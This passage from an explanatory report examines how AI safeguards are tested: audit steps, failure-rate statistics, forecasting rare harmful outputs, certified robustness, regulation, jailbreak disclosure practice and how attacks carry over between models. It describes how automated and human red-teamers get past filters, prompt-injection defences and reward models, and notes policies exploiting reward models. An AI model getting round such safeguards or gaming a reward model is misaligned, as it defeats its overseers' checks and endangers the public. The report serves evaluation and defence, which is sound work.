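Monitoring also has to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use disabled both blocking and logging for about 50,000 contractors. Finding suspicious exchanges afterwards required going back to the raw transcripts.

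## Audit procedures and what a passed test shows

The tests of Anthropic's classifiers are hard to compare because they defined success differently, gave attackers different access and ran for different lengths of time. An audit fixes these choices in advance so that people who did not take part can judge the result. A thorough one has eight steps:

1. Define the failure. The auditors write down what will count before anyone attacks, including how useful a harmful answer has to be. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, note that without written rules, reviewers may reach different verdicts on the same conversation. If the definition comes afterwards, the developer can choose one that the model passes.
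2. Fix the threat model. Otherwise the developer can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic, and a critic can dismiss any failed one as too weak.
3. Grant access to match, on a recorded configuration of the system. Auditors with less access than the expected attackers will miss failures that those attackers can find. If nobody records the configuration, the result may describe a system that is no longer in service.
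4. Choose the attackers and their budget. A weak team can make any system look strong. UK AISI warned in November 2026 that the choice of attack can make tests of AI monitors misleading.
5. Set a stopping rule. Without one, testers can stop whenever the results look good.
6. Adjudicate the finds blind. The people who decide whether a find meets the definition should not know which system or version produced it, because their expectations could affect the verdict.
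7. Retest after repairs, first with the old attacks and then with a new search. Repeating only the old attacks shows that the developer has fixed the known failures, but others may remain.
8. Report the definition, access, configuration, effort and every find. A success rate without these details cannot be compared with any other.

The stopping rule can change a test's result. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of harmful messages and its developer tests it on batches of 300. A single batch has only a 5% chance of containing no misses, but a developer who runs 20 batches has a 63% chance of getting at least one clean batch to publish. Stopping early can also make a system look worse than it is. If testers stop at the first miss and report one miss out of the number of messages they tried, the reported rate will average 4.7% rather than 1%.

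Oathout and colleagues at Scale AI also hide part of each conversation from their graders. The graders first judge the user's request without seeing the model's reply, because a harmless reply makes the request look innocent and a dangerous reply makes it look malicious. They then judge how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. Refusing a legitimate request counts as a failure too, so a model cannot pass by refusing everything.

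A system may need a retest after further training, even if nobody has repaired anything. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked versions of Tulu 3, an openly available language model, from successive stages of its training. Three attacks succeeded within ten attempts 31%, 42% and 50% of the time against the version trained on example answers, and 54%, 79% and 90% of the time after two more stages. An audit of the earlier version would therefore have made the finished model look much more robust than it was.

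A passed audit may support one of four different claims: that failures are rare among sampled inputs, that finding one takes a lot of effort, that failures will remain rare when many more people use the system, or that no failure exists within a defined set of inputs.

### Failure rates on sampled inputs

If a system fails on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in n random trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate of about 3/n. After 300 trials with no failures, the limit is about 1%. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about 3 million trials with no failures.

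When a test finds some failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is higher. Redwood's injury classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries in ordinary passages (0.08%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01% to 0.3%.

These limits apply only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, and an attacker chooses inputs differently. A classifier might allow any harmful message containing a certain rare phrase, which appears in one message in ten million. A test on 3 million messages has a 74% chance of not including the phrase. If the test finds no failures, the testers can correctly conclude that failures are rarer than one in a million, but an attacker who discovers the phrase will succeed every time.

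Testing on hostile inputs makes the rate more relevant but does not solve this problem. In September 2026, Oathout and colleagues sent six models 1,849 prompts that testers had written to obtain help with cyberattacks. An AI judge found violations in 44% of the worst model's replies and in under 1% of those of each of the two best. But each prompt was a single message written in advance, so the low rates do not measure how often someone would succeed after reading the refusals and trying again.

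### The effort needed to find a failure

Computer security experts have long rated systems by their work factor, the amount of computation an adversary needs to break them. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that developers of language models are unlikely to achieve perfect robustness, so they should likewise aim to make attacks too resource-intensive for realistic attackers.

Human attackers' effort is naturally measured in time. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's experts looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. Finding one took 10 minutes in the first system, which still had a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours in the second, which required a new attack.

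This fortyfold difference comes from only one find per system, so it could partly reflect luck. If the experts had a constant chance of success per hour on each system, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 1,600. The need for a new attack is arguably better evidence of improvement than the ratio.

The total hours spent on testing are hard to interpret without knowing the testers' skill. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. If, for example, experts found a failure every 10 hours on average and novices every 1,000 hours, then 40 hours of expert work and 4,000 hours of novice work would each be expected to produce about four failures.

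UK AISI also found that the same model can be much easier to jailbreak for harmful requests outside biology. Models with freely available weights were especially easy to attack. A model's capability was a poor guide to its resistance to attack, since scores on a difficult science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation between models.

For automated attacks, testers can measure effort in queries, computation or money. FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes a test of 1,000 randomly combined jailbreaks and 500 expert-guided ones. It gives the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak for models on which the random search succeeded, and a statistical lower bound on that cost for the others.

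The 3/n rule can give such a bound. If 1,000 candidates drawn independently at random from a pool all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the candidates in that pool would succeed. An attacker drawing from the same pool would therefore need more than 333 tries on average, and multiplying that number by the cost of each try gives a minimum cost in dollars. This minimum doesn't apply to an attacker who has better ideas or copies a published jailbreak.

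In May 2025, UK AISI published *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, an example of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use). It shows how a developer could turn red-teaming results into an estimate of risk. Any such estimate also needs information that red-teaming cannot provide, particularly how many people will attack the system and how long they will persist. Among 1,000 attackers, for example, ten will succeed if 1% have the skill and patience to do so, but only one will if the share is 0.1%.

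### Forecasting rarer failures

A language model's replies to the same query vary, so one safe reply does not rule out a harmful one later. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five openly available models. When they took only each model's most predictable reply, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

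Errors by the AI judge could explain part of this increase. A judge that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests. But only 17.9% of the requests to Olmo 3 had a flagged reply, so the judge's error rate on Olmo 3's replies must have been lower than that. Judge errors probably do not explain most of the Llama result, unless the judge was much less accurate on Llama's replies.

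Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such small probabilities to predict failures that a test is too small to reveal. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, p. Their method forecasts the highest p among n queries from a test with far fewer:

1. Estimate p for each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
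2. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, calculate S, the share of test queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert this score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, for which log S falls along a straight line at high scores. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −log p by the same factor.

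Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, the most dangerous query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test that took one reply to each of 1,000 queries would probably have found no failures.

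Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 automatically written queries for each. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the results for much larger sets. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The alternative method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten:

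| Forecast | Top-ten method | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability (from 1,000 queries) | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The top-ten method is clearly better than the alternative, but some of its forecasts were far off. Its forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the alternative, which is reassuring for safety because a low forecast gives developers false confidence.

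Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses every other wording. In a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 full replies to each query and checked them for a key term. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, the method also correctly predicted whether any query would produce the term in more than half its replies.

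The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. That may be roughly true of ordinary users over a few weeks, but not of attackers who change their approach after each refusal, whom Jones and colleagues did not test. Their forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, whereas a popular service may handle millions of times more queries than any test. A line fitted to ten points can be badly wrong when extended that far, particularly if the test was too small to include the most dangerous kind of query.

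Measuring elicitation probabilities is expensive because it takes so many replies. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful replies more often, draw k replies from the copy, and calculate

(1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities of that reply under the original model and the altered copy. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a harmful reply, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. But the researchers checked it against 10,000 ordinary replies per request, too few to confirm estimates much below one in 10,000. They also found that innocent rewording could change a request's probability by several orders of magnitude,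 so a precise estimate for one wording may be useless for another.

### Mathematical guarantees

A proof can rule out every adversarial input within a defined set, including those that no attacker has thought of. Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain such a proof for large image classifiers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier, g, from any classifier f. To classify an image, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the noise added to each is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

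Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and pB the probability of the next most common. Cohen and colleagues prove that no change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter g's answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) about −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the certified radius R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

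The proof is based on the worst classifier that would give the same probabilities. With two labels, that classifier divides the possible images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. In the example, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the original image. A change of size 1 moves the image two standard deviations closer, leaving 0.33, so 63% of the noisy copies still get the original label. The share falls to 50% at a change of size 1.16, and beyond that the label could change. A real classifier may be more robust, but nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone.

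Testers cannot calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so they estimate it by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the 3/n rule gives pA a lower limit of 0.997 with 95% confidence, and the certified radius with σ = 0.5 is about 1.37. The rule fails against attackers, but it works here because the operator generates the noise, so an attacker who chooses the image still cannot choose which noisy copies g classifies.

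The guarantee comes at a cost in ordinary accuracy. Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Correct, with a certificate | Correct on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1 allows one pixel value to change by 255 (the full range), or 1,000 values to change by 8 each. A change of size 1.16, spread evenly over all 150,000 values in an ImageNet photograph, would alter each by less than one brightness level.

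Such a radius means little for free text, because g cannot add a little noise to a word as it can to a pixel. A program can add noise to the numbers that represent words inside a model, but a certificate for those numbers does not correspond to any natural limit on what a person may type. Researchers can instead delete or replace random words and certify that changing, say, three words will not alter the verdict. But an attacker can rewrite the whole message, and changing three words can make a harmless request harmful, in which case the verdict should change.

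### Official guidance and law

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning gives developers and auditors a common vocabulary for attacks and defences. It is voluntary and sets no required test or pass mark. In January 2025, NIST opened a second round of public comment on a separate draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). CDT (2025), a digital-rights group that commented on the draft, summarises the draft's advice as anticipating a model's risks, planning how to manage them, testing thoroughly before release and monitoring for harm afterwards.

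The British guidance is closer to an audit procedure. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends five steps to developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what assumptions this involves.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers out of the system and those that keep protection up to date.
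3. Gather evidence that they work, with third parties either collecting some of it or assessing it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new attacks may appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and share the reasoning with outside reviewers.

This guidance is also voluntary, and the developer both sets the requirements and decides whether the system has met them. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, released in July 2026, sets a common minimum instead. It lists attacks that a leading model should withstand because other developers already have working defences against them. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, although passing does not certify that a model is secure.

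Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires developers of systems the act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, to give them an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial inputs among the attacks developers must address where appropriate, but doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate or how rigorous the testing must be. When the EU adopted the act in 2024, these duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing.

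### Outside auditors and disclosure

Outside auditors usually depend on the developer for access, fixes and permission to publish. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), he reports that developers listen but dispute how serious the findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act.

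Independent researchers have fewer options. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete procedures for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies require researchers who report jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to join a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from disclosing even repaired vulnerabilities without the company's consent. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability-reporting programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including instructions the model had given for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

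Barton-Cooper and Gleave have an interest in better treatment for testers, but a broader survey supports part of their complaint. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

There is good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret until the developer has fixed it, because publishing it earlier would help attackers. But permanent secrecy makes passed tests less informative. A company that can publish the audits it passes and suppress the others is like the developer who tests 20 batches and reports the clean one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers be allowed to describe their findings in general terms after a repair or a fixed waiting period, and to notify governments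 and other affected developers before then.

Developers and governments also need to agree on how to rate the severity of the flaws that testing finds. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 after Anthropic did not immediately fix the reported jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic has since published a draft framework for rating jailbreaks, noting that no agreed framework existed. Quartz (2026) lists the framework's four criteria as how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broadly it does so, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it.

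Anthropic also opened a programme through which researchers can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. They may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome this but point out that Anthropic has no equivalent programme for jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons.

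Useful disclosure also requires enough detail for someone else to check the finding. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends recording the system, the time, how to reproduce the flaw and which policy it violates. For harmful outputs, it also recommends recording how often they occur across relevant prompts, which would help the developer distinguish a reliable attack from one that worked once by chance.

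Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent organisation eventually receive reports, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected developer and publish statistics on repair times. CERT/CC, a US centre, has played a similar role for ordinary software since 1988, coordinating repairs and public announcements between companies. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, but developers still don't have to respond.

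## How far results carry over between domains

Much of the best evidence on robustness comes from image classifiers and Go programs, but the classifiers and reward models that developers most want to test read text. Four different things might carry over from one domain or model to another:

- a particular attack, used unchanged
- a method of search, run again on the new model
- a defence
- a general conclusion, such as that very capable models can have serious weaknesses

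A method for finding attacks can carry over to a new system even when the attacks it found earlier mostly do not. The original cyclic adversary almost never beat the Go program built on a vision transformer, but after further training the adversary usually won.

### Attacks found on a substitute

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights can develop an attack on a substitute with public weights, then try it on the real target. This often works between image classifiers. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) cites one explanation from earlier research, which is that different image models learn similar non-robust features. These are patterns that help predict the label but that a small change to the image can reverse.

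Whether an attack transfers also depends on what it changes. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) imagine two networks that calculate the same output in different ways. The first turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and outputs w·φ(x). The second uses a rotated version of the list and adjusts its weights to compensate. Any adversarial input works equally well on both because their outputs always match.

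If the attacker can add a change δ directly to the internal numbers, the first network's output changes by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ, where Q is the rotation. When Q is random and δ is the best attack on the first network, the ratio of the second change to the first averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√H. With H = 4,096 internal numbers, the effect on the second network is typically about 1.6% of the effect on the first, and is as likely to hinder the attacker as to help.

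Experiments by Gupta and colleagues fit this account. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. On classifiers that the attack had not used, attacks that altered the images worked about as well, but attacks that altered the internal layers mostly failed. They also developed text attacks on pairs of models that read both text and images. The success rate of a single attack could range from 0% to 100% across 14 other such models.

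Recently measured transfer rates between language models vary just as widely. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) developed 13 kinds of attack on four models and tried them on three others. Average success rates on the new models ranged from 4% to 43% across the kinds of attack. An attack's success when aimed directly at a model did not reliably predict how well it would transfer. Two attacks had similar average success rates when aimed directly at ten models (52% and 49%), but different rates after transfer (8% and 36%). Three others did better on the new models than on the ones they were developed against, probably because the new models had weaker safeguards.

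In Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiment, gradient-guided attacks succeeded 99% of the time on a substitute with 0.5 billion parameters but 15% of the time on a target with 8 billion. Success on the target rose quickly over the first few steps and then levelled off, so more computation on the substitute would probably not have raised it much.

Similar models are more likely to share weaknesses. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) covers 20 openly available language models and 10,329 adversarial inputs. The researchers measured similarity by whether two models' internal states grouped the same harmless prompts together. An input that worked strongly on one model usually worked on a very similar one, while results for dissimilar models varied. When the researchers made a substitute model more like its target, more attacks transferred,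 which suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer.

A successful transfer shows that the target has a weakness, but a failed one is only weak evidence of robustness because a direct search might find different weaknesses, as it did in Go.

### Methods: from images to text

In most computer security, people find the best attacks, using programs as tools. Nasr and colleagues describe image research as an exception, because a simple gradient search found adversarial images far more reliably than any person could. Researchers then tried to repeat this success with text, where gradients are much less useful. One standard method takes 500 steps, with 512 queries at each, to optimise just 20 tokens. The basic loop of proposing, scoring and improving an input did carry over to text, but with language models or people proposing the inputs.

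The domains differ in other ways that affect testing:

| | Images | Go | Safety classifiers for text | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker varies | Continuous pixel values | Moves | Discrete tokens | Discrete tokens |
| Usual limit on the attacker | A small change to each pixel | The rules of the game | None on the wording | None for outsiders; often a drift penalty for a policy |
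| Reference judgement | The original image's label | The result of the game | A human or AI verdict, often disputed | Which of two responses is better |
| Can the model decline to answer? | Only if designed to | No | Yes, by blocking, at the cost of false alarms | Not usually |

In a 2025 position paper, Rando and colleagues argue that the move to language models has made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. The problems are harder to define because "harmful" has no formal meaning and nothing limits the attacker to small changes to the input. Even altering the model may count as an attack, because someone who retrains a language model with public weights may get the dangerous instructions they wanted, whereas retraining an image classifier to make mistakes gains them nothing.

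The problems are harder to solve because developers cannot prove a model is safe without a precise definition of safety, and cannot easily generate strong attacks to train against. They are harder to evaluate because judges disagree about harm, and companies update their models without announcing it, so others cannot repeat a test.

This argument applies less strongly to safety classifiers than to the chatbots they protect. A classifier has a fixed set of possible labels, and its operator can measure false alarms on ordinary traffic. Howe and colleagues chose to study classifiers partly because success is unambiguous once the correct label is known, though people can still disagree about which label is correct.

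Rando and colleagues also describe four alternative views. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have moved from toy versions to real ones. This may be true, but the real problems would still be hard.

Rando and colleagues argue that harmful answers are hard to prevent because the same content can take many forms, and because a user can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. They are replying to the view that preventing harmful answers should be easier than classifying images, since a language model only has to avoid certain content in every context, while an image classifier has to recognise guacamole and also never mistake a cat for it.

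Some developers argue that several imperfect layers of defence can make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that layering protects users, but worry that complex and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test. Anthropic has partly addressed this concern by publishing tests of its classifiers that report the effect of each layer separately.

Rando and colleagues think newer models are broadly harder to attack in the average case, but they see little improvement in the worst case. Later evidence is mixed. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the 13 attacks succeeded 59% of the time on average against GPT-3.5 and 17% against the newer o1-mini, but 62% against Qwen3-235B, which is newer still. The time UK AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to hours. Attacks on the best-defended systems therefore take more effort but are still possible. Whether that counts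 as progress depends on whether the system has to resist every attacker or only those with limited resources.

### Do people still find better attacks than programs?

Rando and colleagues also claimed that people outperformed automated methods at finding the worst inputs for language models. Even in 2025 the evidence was mixed. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated approaches did better on most types of security challenge. Users who relied entirely on automation succeeded 76.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for those who combined it with manual work. But if users chose their own approach, the gap may partly reflect skill, since more skilled users may have been more likely to write programs.

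In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported the opposite result. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, people succeeded every time and an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. However, the human figure pools attempts by more than 500 contest participants. If 500 people each had a 1% chance of solving a scenario, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. The result shows that the search missed attacks people could find, but not that a typical person was better than the search.

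By July 2026, OpenAI had an automated attacker that did better than human testers. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a version of GPT-5.5 to find prompt injections, with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a flagship model. They tested it against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a 2025 contest that it had not trained on. An ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human contestants when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did better when it could try attacks on the target first, and the trained attacker did better still. The trained attacker also achieved all three of its goals against a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office.

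Other results from 2026 support this. Anthropic's automated tester found more serious jailbreaks than people did in nearly every comparison, and AI agents can now design some attacks themselves. The claim that people are better was reasonable in early 2025 but no longer holds in general. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack or scenarios that their system would miss. The researchers chose the system's goals and where it could attack, and making those choices is an important part of a human tester's job.

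### Defences against unfamiliar attacks

Image researchers learned that training on a fixed collection of adversarial inputs gives little protection against new ones. According to Nasr and colleagues, only training that searches for new attacks as the model changes has produced meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of attack used in the search. The same lesson applies to text, where Nasr and colleagues tested three language-model defences trained on previously generated attacks and broke each one with at least a 96% success rate.

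How well robustness carries over also depends on the strength of the training attack. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, training against a strong search protected classifiers against a weaker one, but training on random tokens gave little protection against the strong search. Small classifiers trained this way still failed against it more than half the time, and large ones benefited even less.

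OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best evidence so far that a text defence can carry over to unfamiliar attacks. Wallace and colleagues trained it on their attacker's prompt injections but held back the strongest attacks, some datasets and every software-engineering task. The model resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out group, and 89% in the best case. When the attacker could test its attacks on GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios, it succeeded less than 4% of the time.

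Variety may be part of the explanation. In early experiments with a single defending model, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks. An attacker trained against nine models learned to look for each model's weaknesses, and attacks that worked on one often failed on the others.

The Go experiments suggest that a harder test for GPT-5.6 would be an attacker trained against it. KataGo also became very good at stopping the original cyclic adversary, until researchers trained that adversary further against the improved program. OpenAI's attacker had trained against models up to GPT-5.5. It could adapt each attack to GPT-5.6, but the reported results do not include an attacker whose weights were trained against that model.

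### The argument from Go

Tseng and colleagues draw a wider conclusion from their experiments. Their argument has three premises:

1. Go is an unusually favourable setting for robustness.
2. Simple defences failed there.
3. Defences that fail in a favourable setting will probably fail in less favourable ones.

Simple defences will therefore probably not make AI systems robust in more open domains. Rando and colleagues similarly argue that if researchers cannot solve a narrow, well-defined problem such as small perturbations to images, there is little hope of solving vaguer ones.

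There are good reasons to accept the first premise. The best Go programs play far better than people, the attacker can make only legal moves, and it is always clear who won. Making a Go program robust also need not weaken it in ordinary games, whereas making an image classifier robust tends to reduce its accuracy on ordinary images.

Go's rules still leave an attacker many options. With 200 legal moves at each of 100 turns, an attacker has about 10^230 possible sequences, roughly the number of 49-token messages with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The attacker can also spend the whole game steering towards a rare position, where a single mistake by the opponent can lose the game. A classifier that judges one message at a time gives an attacker less opportunity for this kind of steering.

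The second premise is well supported for the three defences that Tseng and colleagues tested, since newly trained adversaries beat all of them. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it, but they tested neither, so their results don't support the premise for those defences. OpenAI's training of GPT-5.6 resembles the first suggestion on a much larger scale, and its early results are better than those in Go.

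The third premise is the weakest because domains cannot be ranked on a single scale from favourable to unfavourable. Text classifiers have disputed labels and inputs that can be worded in endless ways, but they also have advantages that Go programs lack.

Self-play may make Go programs more vulnerable to adversarial attacks than text classifiers are. KataGo learned almost entirely from games against itself, while text classifiers learn from data that people wrote or labelled, often including real attacks. If self-play causes the weakness, the KataGo result may not apply to classifiers. However, a network trained only on human games was also vulnerable, so self-play cannot be the whole explanation.

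The attackers in Go could practise without limit against a frozen copy of their victim, but the operator of a safety classifier can restrict queries, close accounts and update the classifier. These measures make it harder to develop an attack. They help much less against an attack that is already known, such as the cyclic strategy in Go after people had learned it.

A filter can block any doubtful input, whereas a Go program has to make a move. This is an advantage when false alarms do little harm, as with Redwood's story filter. When they do serious harm, the operator can't block very much. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters for prompt injections, and their automated search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful inputs looked like ordinary text, so a stricter threshold would also have blocked many harmless messages.

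Blocking inputs on which the model has low confidence works only if its confidence is low when it is wrong. The Go program KataGo predicted a win with high confidence until just before its ring of stones was captured. A filter that was equally confident in its errors would let adversarial inputs through at almost any threshold.

The Go results give only moderate support to predictions about text, and direct tests of language-model defences are now better evidence. But Go does show that adversarial failures can persist in a highly capable system. KataGo was already far better than any human at ordinary Go, and it still made mistakes that an amateur could avoid. Failures in image classifiers and language models may therefore not disappear as the models improve.

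### From text classifiers to reward models

Attacks that work on text classifiers mostly don't work on reward models, even though both are often language models with a small added layer. An older synonym-swapping attack rarely fooled the reward models that Bukharin and colleagues tested, while attack models trained to fool them usually succeeded.

Swapping synonyms can push a text across a classifier's threshold, but it rarely changes which of two responses a reward model ranks higher. A developer who tested only with attacks borrowed from text classifiers would therefore have greatly overestimated the reward models' robustness. The approach of training an attacker carried over, but it needed a new objective.

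Howe and colleagues' experiments come closer to linking classifiers and reward models. Two of their classification tasks used human preferences between responses, the kind of data used to train reward models. On a harmlessness task, training against the strong search again protected against the weaker one. But these classifiers only assigned labels, and nobody trained a policy against them, so the experiment does not show how the same defence would affect over-optimisation.

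The argument from Go may apply better to reward models than to safety classifiers. Someone attacking a commercial service rarely gets unlimited practice against a frozen victim, but a policy training against a fixed reward model gets something close to it. The reward model also has to score every response it receives. Unlike the attacker in Go, however, the policy starts from fluent text and is often penalized for drifting from its starting point, so it may never reach the reward model's worst errors. Developers can also stop training to update the reward model.

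Reward models can also have something like a filter's option to reject. For example, Beigi and colleagues' Auditor lowers the reward for suspicious responses. False alarms might do little harm here because the policy can learn to give a different good response. As with filters, this approach would depend on recognising which scores are doubtful, and the score alone cannot show this when a reward model gives gibberish its highest scores.

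The table summarises the evidence for each kind of carry-over:

| | Has carried over | Has not carried over | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Changes to images, between similar classifiers; some text attacks, between language models; the cyclic attack, between Go programs | Most changes to a model's internal numbers; most of Bukharin and colleagues' attacks, between reward models | Attacks found on public reward models, against the private ones that leading developers use |
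| Methods of search | The loop of proposing, scoring and improving, from images to text; trained attackers, from chatbots to reward models | Cheap, reliable gradient search, from images to text | AI agents that design new attacks on reward models |
| Defences | Training on varied prompt injections, to unfamiliar attacks and tasks | Training on a fixed set of attacks, to new attacks; guarantees for small perturbations, to free text | GPT-5.6's training, against an attacker newly trained on GPT-5.6; training a Go program against varied opponents |
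| General conclusions | Good average performance can hide serious failures, in all four domains | The superiority of programs over people, from images to early language models | Whether a text filter can stop newly trained attackers by rejecting doubtful inputs at an acceptable cost |
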